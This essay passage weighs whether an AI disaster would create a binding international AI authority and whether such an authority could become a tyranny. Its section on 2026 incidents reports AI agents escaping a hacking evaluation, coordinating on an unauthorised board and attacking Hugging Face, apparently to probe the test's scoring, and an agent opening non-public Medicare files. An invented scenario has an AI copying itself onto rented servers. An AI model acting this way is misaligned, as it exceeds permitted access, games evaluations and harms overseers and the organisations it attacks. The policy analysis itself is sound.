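An AI disaster would probably lead to more cooperation between governments and give some of them much greater powers at home, but it probably wouldn't produce a body that could overrule the United States or China. The outcome depends much more on whom the disaster hurts and whether governments agree about its cause than on the motives of the people who ask for such a body.

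### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem and makes policy change easier for a time. The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it so that researchers could test it. Under Birkland's definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event must be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and the public must learn of the event at about the same time as officials.

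Birkland (1998) calls natural disasters and industrial accidents "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will change anything. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* shows that most of them change which issues dominate debate. Changing the law is harder. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but don't often lead to new policy, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later.

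According to DeLeo and colleagues, an event has more influence if it is severe and seems to come without warning. Its influence also depends on how people describe the problem and which agencies already deal with it. A single disaster seldom creates an opportunity for new policy, but a series of them is more likely to. Even then, legislators have to act while the press and public are still paying attention, and many of the laws they pass only give more money to existing programmes.

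Covid-19 fits the definition badly. Experts had long expected a pandemic, and this one spread over months and affected every country. It got a lot of attention from Congress and the press, but by early 2021 American policymakers had learned little from it that they could apply to similar dangers. AI could also do its damage gradually, through years of fraud, lost jobs and small failures, and then there would be no single moment when governments felt they had to act.

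### The Chatham House argument

The strongest case that a crisis could bring binding rules for AI comes from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), published by Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. It argues that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction does governments and companies too much harm to ignore. The United States can regulate its AI companies by itself, so it has no incentive to accept limits by treaty. China can't accept inspections that would show outsiders its confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In the paper's view, better summits won't change either position, but a disaster might.

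They don't want a crisis and accept that past crises have often produced bad rules, but they say international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. That is mostly true, with exceptions. Governments banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967 before anyone had put one there, and banned biological weapons in 1972 without a disaster to prompt them. Neither treaty created an inspectorate, so foresight has at least been enough to produce weak agreements.

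Chatham House names four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules:

- **Framing.** People have to see the event as a shared danger that calls for an exceptional response, and not as one company's mistake.
- **Legitimate authority.** Somebody must be able to take decisions quickly, and others must accept their right to do so.
- **Existing pathways.** Laws, forums or emergency procedures must already exist, because crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
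- **Aligned incentives.** Enough of the important governments and companies must gain from the new rules to keep them going afterwards.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 did best on all four. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Economists understood fairly well how the panic spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and used them within days. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic policy, and in 2009 its members turned an existing committee of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. The new Basel III international standards required banks to hold more capital, with extra requirements for the largest.

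But the Financial Stability Board can't order a government or a bank to do anything. It monitors risks, publishes standards and reviews how well its members follow them, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Basel III takes effect only when national regulators write it into their own rules, and some have done so late or only in part. The most successful of the three cases got as far as convening and reporting on the ladder of powers. Countries kept the power to close banks. Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

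WannaCry was malicious software that encrypted people's files for ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of England's hospital trusts, cost the National Health Service £92 million, and did about $8 billion of damage worldwide. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. The UK's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response because people trusted its technical knowledge. The government later strengthened its central arrangements for handling cyber emergencies.

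WannaCry changed very little internationally. Many governments condemned attacks on hospitals, but no institution had the job of doing more. Three months before the attack, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and an independent body, which he compared to the IAEA, to investigate attacks by governments. He repeated the call days after WannaCry. The United States and others later blamed North Korea for the attack, but governments still haven't created the body because the ones with the best hackers didn't want it.

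Chatham House cites Covid-19 as a warning. The pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Governments argued over the virus's origin, distrusted one another's experts and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization had no means of enforcement, and governments have since given it only modest new powers.

One condition Chatham House identifies is that the harm must fall on all the major powers equally. Covid-19 came close to meeting it, since it struck every permanent member of the Security Council within weeks, but the dispute over its origin still spoiled cooperation. An AI disaster could easily cause the same kind of dispute, because the company that built the system would hold most of the evidence about what went wrong. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* also stresses the flood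 of misinformation during the pandemic, and AI has since made convincing fakes much easier to make.

In the three cases, crises strengthened existing bodies and made them work together more closely, but none led to an authority that could compel a powerful state. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Chernobyl accident, but the conventions that followed it gave nobody the power to inspect or close a reactor. The Security Council came closest to being an exception when it began to make laws for every state after 11 September 2001. But it already had the legal power to give binding orders, and its strongest members wanted them.

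### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs or using websites. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to work out how the test's scoring system worked.

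Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests because a configuration error had given them internet access. In September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a government review found the agent hadn't reached sensitive personal data. All of this happened before the companies released the systems to customers. The UN's scientific panel on AI called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

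The incidents drew attention, but the practical responses were more limited. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that September's UN debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

| Response | What it does | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses (August and September) | OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some training and testing | No: each company decides when to resume |
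| Security Council briefing (23 September) | Experts and company heads described the risks | No: the Council ordered nothing |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (late September) | The two governments talk and warn each other | No: either can stop |
| White House accord (29 September) | Six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors | No: it has no legal force |
| Bridgetown call (November) | The UN secretary-general asked governments to begin talks on a common framework | No |

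Some American states have binding laws on the most capable AI systems, but the best known came before the incidents. California's governor signed its law in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the same year, although it takes effect only in January 2027. The UN's scientific panel and its regular dialogue on AI also date from 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Counting any of these as results of the crisis would exaggerate its effect.

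The pauses were the quickest response. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it also shelved a model planned for October. These decisions probably cost the companies a lot of money. They may also have reduced the pressure for outside control, since a government can more easily leave a danger to companies that appear to be dealing with it.

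France called the Security Council's first briefing on the danger of people losing control of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He also wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and quick reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

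Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, the administration's word for AI in general (Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026)). He had said much the same to the Council a year earlier, and in February he told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). American policy on this point was the same before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

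China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported global cooperation but used much of his speech to attack "digital hegemony", by which he apparently meant American policy (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'*). He said technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, but that falls well short of inviting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

Days later, the two governments did agree to create a new forum, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that Beijing's uses "AI" where Washington's uses "SI". In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare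 methods of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

This is probably the most useful result of the year, because a sudden AI failure could look like an attack by the other side. The incidents may not have caused it, since the leaders were also bargaining over trade. Such channels are also easy to close. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and contact remained limited even after the two sides agreed to restore it (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). A working group on military crisis communication first met only in November 2026.

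António Guterres made the broadest appeal at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that month, asking countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He also wanted independent oversight to back it (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", and that companies should have to accept its principles to sell in their markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). If large markets followed his advice, companies that refused would face a real penalty, though national governments would impose it. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to prepare for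 the next round of its global dialogue in May 2027.

### What minor harms can tell us

Nobody died in the incidents of 2026, and most people's lives went on as before, so the incidents are weak evidence of how governments would react to thousands of deaths. Within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to rewrite its laws on terrorist financing, a step it wasn't close to taking the day before the attacks. Someone who had studied the milder attacks of the 1990s would probably have underestimated this response.

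Covid-19 is a reason not to assume that enough deaths would overcome any objection to such an authority. The United States, the strongest state, wanted new international rules after the September 11 attacks in 2001, but when the pandemic came in 2020 the strongest states were quarrelling with each other, as they still are.

The events of 2026 are better evidence of how governments first react when alarmed. They turned to their own companies, to allies and to direct talks with their main rival. A larger disaster would probably push them further in the same directions, at least at first, because those arrangements would already exist. But it might also happen under different leaders. Trump's opposition to global governance is unusually firm, and a future president with doubts about AI could respond to the same disaster quite differently.

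The incidents may also matter more as a series. If a serious failure occurs in 2028, people will remember Hugging Face and Medicare, and companies will find it harder to claim nobody could have foreseen it.

### When a crisis strengthens one government

The main alternative to a world authority is for governments to treat AI as a national security matter. A disaster would then give new powers to one country or alliance, which would use them against its rivals as well as the danger.

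The United States has already used power of this kind. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, it ordered Anthropic with a single directive to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days (Biometric Update). No international body has ever done anything comparable. People in other countries who relied on the models had no say in the US decision.

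American officials would like to extend this influence. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a policy of getting other countries to adopt American technology so that American standards become the world's in practice. State Department official Jacob Helberg called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", though open to working with partners on particular security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). After a disaster, the same officials could decide who gets advanced chips and on what terms. Other countries might then face strict enforcement without having joined any treaty.

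In a 2009 article, Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who helped develop securitisation theory, described "macrosecuritisation", which presents a threat as one to something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. Their main example is the Cold War, when each side persuaded many countries to see their separate fears as parts of one struggle. That worked because the threat was another group of people. Nuclear weapons and climate change threaten everyone, and appeals to act together against them have been much less successful. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, say that every attempt with these two dangers has failed so far.

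The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears tried to explain such failures. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a kind of security policy meant to protect humanity as a whole, and in his later dissertation he examined why states don't adopt one. He argues in the dissertation's abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, that success depends on whether the great powers agree. No world body can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and then act on it, so those few governments decide. They can see a danger as a threat to humanity or as something a rival might use against them. When they fear the rival more, each looks after itself.

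Sears names three conditions that affect which fear prevails. The first is how stable the balance of power is, since governments take fewer risks for the common good when a rival is catching up. The others are the influence of domestic interest groups and leaders' personal beliefs about the threat.

The balance between the United States and China is shifting, which favours rivalry. Among American AI companies, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have supported a slower pace, while those of Nvidia and Meta want to press on. A disaster could change leaders' beliefs faster than the other conditions. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both came to fear nuclear war, and they signed a missile treaty in 1987.

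Sears studied AI, the Biological Weapons Convention and the attempt to control atomic energy. Of these, the convention gives the least reason to expect a strong authority. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have added inspections. An international authority may require agreement between great powers, but those powers can also agree on something much weaker.

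The theory is circular if the only evidence that leaders feared a rival more than the danger is that they failed to cooperate. Sears's conditions help because an observer can check at least the balance of power before a crisis. But with only three cases, the conditions are a plausible explanation that has not been well tested.

Delay may make cooperation harder too. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb to examine how governments come to depend on a technology that could destroy them. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, thinks the rival powers' habits of thought provided the intellectual justification for deterrence and hid the alternative. Armies, banks and hospitals are starting to depend on AI in a similar way. A ban that would have been expensive but feasible in 2026 might be nearly impossible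 by the time a disaster makes people want it.

### Two invented disasters

Chatham House's four factors are easier to judge with particular events in mind. Both of these are invented.

In the first scenario, the shared outage, an American company loses control of an AI system during a test. The system copies itself onto rented servers around the world and disrupts power and payments in the United States and China for ten days. Several thousand people die in each country, mostly in hospitals.

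In the second scenario, about ten people use an AI model that anyone can download to help make a virus, which they release at a European airport. The virus kills 30,000 people, most of them in Europe and India. Police catch the group within a month.

| Factor | The shared outage | The small group's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | A common danger, if Beijing believes it was an accident | Terrorism, with a dispute over whether to blame the model |
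| Legitimate authority | Weak: the company knows most, and neither government trusts the other's experts | Fairly strong: police, health agencies and the Security Council have accepted roles |
| Existing pathways | The incident channel and the US-China dialogue | Security Council laws on terrorism and weapons |
| Aligned incentives | Both want to prevent a repeat, but each fears the other will secretly resume | Nearly all governments want to stop such groups |
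| Most likely result | Joint limits and mutual inspection by the two powers | Binding orders to all states, which national police carry out |

The shared outage comes closer to what Chatham House recommends, since both powers would be hurt and would see the same danger. Much would depend on the first few days, when Chinese officials would see an American system attacking their power grid and might take it for sabotage. The United States would have to hand over records that also revealed how its best AI worked. If it refused, the two governments could end up closer to war than to a treaty.

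If they came to trust each other's account of the disaster, they might accept mutual inspection of large data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile factories. They could then use their control over the supply of chips to make other countries follow the same limits. The result would resemble MIRI's draft agreement and would be an unprecedented authority over every country except the two that ran it. The Security Council could quickly make the limits binding on everyone if they asked it to, but either country could later veto a finding that it had broken them.

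In the small group's attack, the harm is spread less evenly, which by Chatham House's reasoning should make cooperation harder. But the Security Council's history suggests that binding orders might come faster. Since 2004, its Resolution 1540 has required all states to keep biological weapons away from private groups, and the Council could add duties to screen DNA orders or restrict the most dangerous AI models. The permanent members would give up little, because the orders would be aimed mainly at terrorists and countries with weak laws. Russia and China voted for the Council's law on foreign fighters in 2014, only months after Russia annexed Crimea.

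The model's origin could prevent agreement. If the group had used a Chinese model, American politicians would probably demand a ban on Chinese AI, and Beijing would reject any resolution that seemed to accept the blame. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so governments would also have to watch laboratories, suppliers and perhaps ordinary users. National police and intelligence agencies would gain most of the new powers. The Security Council would issue the legal order but could do little to check how states used it, and some would use it against their opponents, as they did after 2001.

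Neither disaster would be likely to lead to a body that could punish the United States or China against its will. The Baruch Plan would have created such a body, and it failed a year after the most destructive war in history. A series of disasters could make one more likely, especially if the two powers had tried to police each other after one disaster and failed to prevent the next. They would then have direct evidence that policing each other wasn't enough.

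Governments would need to stay frightened for a long time to create such an authority. The IAEA began work more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and it had far less power than an authority created in response to an AI disaster would need. A new authority would have to hire inspectors, find the world's chips and agree on what to look for, while companies and armed forces pressed to resume their work.

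## Could the authority be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent?

An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere might also be strong enough to rule everyone. If it became a tyranny, there might be nobody outside it to bring it down. Even the leading critics of such an authority mostly accept that a small risk of tyranny is worth taking if extinction is otherwise likely. Critics and supporters disagree about how large the two risks are, and there is little evidence about either.

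### Why totalitarian states ended

The best-known version of this warning is *The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008). Caplan describes totalitarian governments as trying to remake human nature, which takes police terror and control of the economy, the press and the army. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China killed about 110 million civilians. Yet Nazi rule lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less violent after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such governments are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky, and he leans towards luck.

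Only defeat in war removed the Nazis, since Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. The Soviet and Chinese systems were vulnerable when new leaders took over. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. Caplan points out that these reforms came when life was comparatively good, whereas Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. He therefore rejects the common explanation that the systems changed because they had failed economically. The new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them.

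Caplan thinks they lost faith largely because they could compare their countries with richer and freer ones. Senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves. A regime can shut itself off, as Communist Albania did and North Korea still does, but then it can't borrow ideas from abroad. In time it falls so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian state therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to the outside world and growing weaker than its rivals.

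A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this choice. No foreign army could defeat it, its officials would have no better-run country to visit, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be more stable than the twentieth-century world was, because none would make the others look bad.

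He admits that there are very few historical cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one. North Korea, a closed country ruled by one family since 1948, fits his theory well. Khrushchev's reforms fit it less well. Stalin had killed many of his own senior officials, so the survivors had good reason to want less terror, whatever they knew about life in the West. Officials of a world tyranny would have the same reason to want less terror.

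### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Everything he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic tests for personality become cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use them | 3% |
| The same tests exist, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
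| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He calls these figures guesswork and offers them so that others can say where they disagree. The last two differ by a factor of 250, so in his view nearly all the danger comes from political unification. If the world could only keep all its countries or merge into one, the overall figure of 5 per cent would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a merger.

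*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, puts the chance lower, at under 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan repeated his 5 per cent estimate on Econlib (2008) but said he lost no sleep over it.

Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically but fears it would decay later, when no free country remained to offer an alternative.

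Like Peter Thiel, Caplan worries that people will unite the world because of exaggerated fears of disaster. But he accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. His argument therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, a question he doesn't try to answer in his chapter.

He also thinks that tyrannies handle some disasters badly. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and people under such rulers are afraid to report bad news. Yet Stalin built an atomic bomb very quickly, because that mostly took resources and orders. A tyrannical AI authority would probably be good at closing data centres but much worse at learning from its staff that its safety tests had stopped working.

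### Mistakes with nobody to correct them

A world government could also do lasting harm without being cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that some systems keep improving while others decay. Industries with many competing firms tend to innovate, but individual firms grow more slowly as they age. Large software systems become so tangled that programmers eventually replace them, legal codes get more complicated and harder to change, and empires rise and fall.

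In a competitive industry, new firms replace those that fail. Hanson worries that a world government would be like an old firm with no competitor to replace it. Without rivals, officials would also be freer to suppress dissent and pursue their own interests. His analogies can't show that a world government would decay. He also leaves open whether a simple body, made of parts that can change separately, would avoid the problem.

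Policy differences between countries help people notice mistakes. In the spring of 2020, Sweden kept its primary schools open while most of Europe closed them, so researchers could compare the results. If a world health authority had ordered every school to close, they could not have made that comparison. An AI authority could similarly require one flawed safety method everywhere, or ban the line of research that would have revealed the flaw.

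In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also prefer institutions that correct errors. They defend markets and democracy as the best way to manage even the distant future, and they compare people who predict an AI catastrophe to Karl Marx. Marx saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating power, but he didn't foresee that elected governments would respond with the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib accept that existing institutions may need radical updating for AI, but they think adapting them is safer than replacing them.

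This is a good argument about mistakes people survive, since workers could still vote for pensions decades after the first factories opened. Extinction would leave nobody to vote for better AI rules, so the argument is much stronger against an authority created to deal with lost jobs than against one created to prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone.

Hanson has since come to fear a world government that runs well but has bad goals, rather than one that decays. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that a world government of any present type probably wouldn't last long, because such governments seem less competent at larger scales. A competent one might use futarchy, his own proposal to let betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed aim. If he is right, incompetence is some protection against permanent tyranny, but campaigners for an AI authority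 naturally want a competent one.

### Barnett on an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, applied the worry to AI in 2023. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for over ten years with no fixed end date. A short pause could easily grow into a long one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

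Barnett gives two reasons why an AI pause might last. If companies had to prove their systems safe before resuming, they might fail for decades, because even an AI that was hiding its intentions could pass the tests. Computing power would also accumulate during the pause, so ending it would cause a sudden jump in AI ability. The longer governments waited, the more frightening that jump would look.

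Meanwhile the pause would get harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. In image recognition, better methods halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years and methods improve at that nine-month rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would be matched in ten years by one that costs about $600. If a ban stopped all progress in hardware but not in methods, the cost would still fall to about $10,000, while a ban only on methods research would let it fall to about $6 million.

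Controlling research therefore matters more than controlling chips, but research is much harder to control because it consists largely of small experiments and shared ideas. Barnett concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades might take "a global police state", and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He compares the problem to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate even though a country profits far less from being one than it would from advanced AI.

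Barnett doesn't claim that supporters of a pause want a police state, and he says his conclusion depends on how well countries can cooperate. If enforcing the pause required cameras in every home, most voters and governments would probably let AI development resume, so the pause would fail without producing a tyranny. His argument also has little force against a pause of a few years, while training a frontier system still takes thousands of chips.

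Barnett agreed that a police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe. He opposed risking one because he thought the arguments for catastrophe had little to do with how real AI systems behaved. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The attack on Hugging Face weakened that part of his case, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break in. It showed that a system can understand what people want and still do something else, though it didn't show that AI will kill everyone.

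### AI as a tool of enforcement

Mass surveillance used to need an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and a larger number of informants to watch some 16 million people. At the same ratio of employees to population, a world government would need over 45 million employees. AI can transcribe calls, recognise faces and flag suspicious messages with very few people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching a whole population.

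Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make a tyranny last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from sceptics inside the ruling party. On this view, AI matters most if it can replace officials and soldiers. In August 1991, a coup by Communist hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. AI-controlled weapons might have attacked it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more generally that states have had to restrain themselves because they depended on their people, and that AI could end this dependence.

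AI might also solve the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention and the ageing and death of leaders among the things that have made institutions unstable. A sufficiently advanced AI system could keep a detailed record of a ruler's aims and continue to pursue them after the ruler died, and seeing life in other countries would give it no reason to abandon them.

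A milder danger is that enforcement could become too thorough. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns of "perfect enforcement", in which AI detects and punishes even the smallest offence. People have often broken bad laws for years before governments repealed them. For example, gay people who lived together in secret helped persuade others that laws against homosexuality were wrong, but perfect enforcement would have put them in prison before they could do so.

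*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely on the threat of punishment, which can't deter an AI agent from breaking the law, and agents can operate across borders. AI may also leave many citizens unemployed and angry. These problems are real for a single country, but they would trouble a world authority less if it controlled the supply of chips and could limit which agents existed.

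So it matters a great deal whether the authority would keep the AI it denied to everyone else. If governments obeyed MIRI's draft agreement, no tyrant would have a superintelligence either. Under the monopoly version of MAGIC, whoever captured the institution would gain the means to stay in power. Neither plan would prevent governments from using existing models for surveillance.

### A body limited to one technology

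An AI authority need not be a world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* defines a world government as one that unites all humankind under one political authority. None of the proposed AI bodies would do that, since states would keep their armies. Caplan's estimate of the danger depends on whether the number of independent countries falls. It wouldn't fall under these proposals, so his estimate would be nearer 0.1 per cent than 25 per cent.

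However, Caplan expects limited bodies to grow, and gives the example of a world environmental agency. Environmental rules affect the whole economy, so an agency able to enforce them would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and political union might follow. If hospitals, banks and armies all come to depend on AI, the same could happen to a body that decides which AI they may use.

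Caplan's main evidence that countries will give up sovereignty peacefully was the European Union. Since he wrote, the United Kingdom has left the EU and the United States has left the World Health Organization. Eighteen years are too few to refute a forecast for a thousand, but recent history gives little sign of the drift he described.

People could also still move to a better-governed country under an AI authority, though they couldn't escape the AI rules by doing so. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Ilya Somin calls this freedom to move "foot voting" and fears that a world government would end it.

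A state's right to leave the authority is less secure than it looks. If a country left to build a superintelligence, it would revive the danger the authority was created to prevent, so the others would be tempted to treat its departure as an attack. MIRI's draft would allow them to disrupt that country's work. The United States or China could probably leave anyway, because other countries would hesitate to attack a nuclear power, but Brazil or Indonesia would find it much harder. Making it easier to leave would weaken the authority's ability to deal with the danger, and this conflict has no simple solution.

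### Tyranny without an authority

Rejecting an authority doesn't remove the risk of tyranny. A single company or country might win the race to build very advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or coalition much stronger than the rest of the world combined could become the world government in practice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the winner might use its lead to stop every other AI programme, by threats or by war. The winner would then have as much power as the strictest proposals would give an authority, without agreeing to any limits.

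Bostrom raised this possibility with Caplan before 2008. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves long enough to dominate the world. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, which supports his view. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also lists an outcome in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could give a far greater advantage than the four-year atomic monopoly did.

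Power might become concentrated without a government or company having to defeat its rivals. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AI as capable as people concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions.

Many separate emergencies could also lead to something similar. After a series of AI disasters, each government might monitor its own researchers, then its own internet users, and keep those powers afterwards. If every large country did so, people would have few freer places to compare with their own. Caplan's argument about Orwell's three superstates would then apply even without an international authority.

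Defenders of stronger global institutions have long complained that critics overlook such dangers. A speaker quoted in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* says people blame governments for what they visibly do and forget what happens without them. He claims that Somalia without a government was worse for the average person than Stalin's Soviet Union, which is doubtful given the famines and mass arrests under Stalin. But the complaint is fair, because an authority should be compared with the world that would exist without it, and that world may be getting less free.

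### A comparison with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose that without an authority there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction and a 3 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. An authority cuts the chance of extinction to 4 per cent but raises the chance of tyranny to 8 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the 6-point drop in the risk of extinction outweighs the 5-point rise in the risk of tyranny, so the authority is narrowly worth having. If it instead raises the chance of tyranny to 12 per cent, a 9-point rise, it is not worth having.

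Lasting tyranny and extinction may not be equally bad. If lasting tyranny is *w* times as bad as extinction, the net benefit is 6 − 5*w* in the milder case and 6 − 9*w* in the worse one.

| How bad tyranny is | Net benefit if tyranny risk rises to 8% | Net benefit if it rises to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as bad as extinction (*w* = 0.25) | +4.75 | +3.75 |
| Half as bad (*w* = 0.5) | +3.5 | +1.5 |
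| Equally bad (*w* = 1) | +1 | −3 |
| Twice as bad (*w* = 2) | −4 | −12 |

The authority stops being worthwhile at *w* = 1.2 in the milder case and at about 0.67 in the worse one. People who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether the authority is worthwhile.

No experiment can measure *w*. Extinction would kill everyone, while even the Khmer Rouge, who killed a larger share of their people than any other totalitarian regime, left about three-quarters of Cambodians alive. If a tyranny ended after a thousand years, people would be free to build something better. But Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, and someone who expects tyranny to be cruel and permanent could reasonably conclude that it would be.

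The probabilities matter even more. This table changes one input at a time and treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

| Change | Helps by | Harms by | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Extinction risk starts at 2%, and the authority removes the same share of it | 1.2 | 5 | −3.8 |
| Extinction risk starts at 50%, and the authority removes the same share of it | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| The authority works half as well, cutting extinction risk only to 7% | 3 | 5 | −2 |
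| The AI race would itself cause an 8% risk of tyranny | 6 | 0 | +6 |

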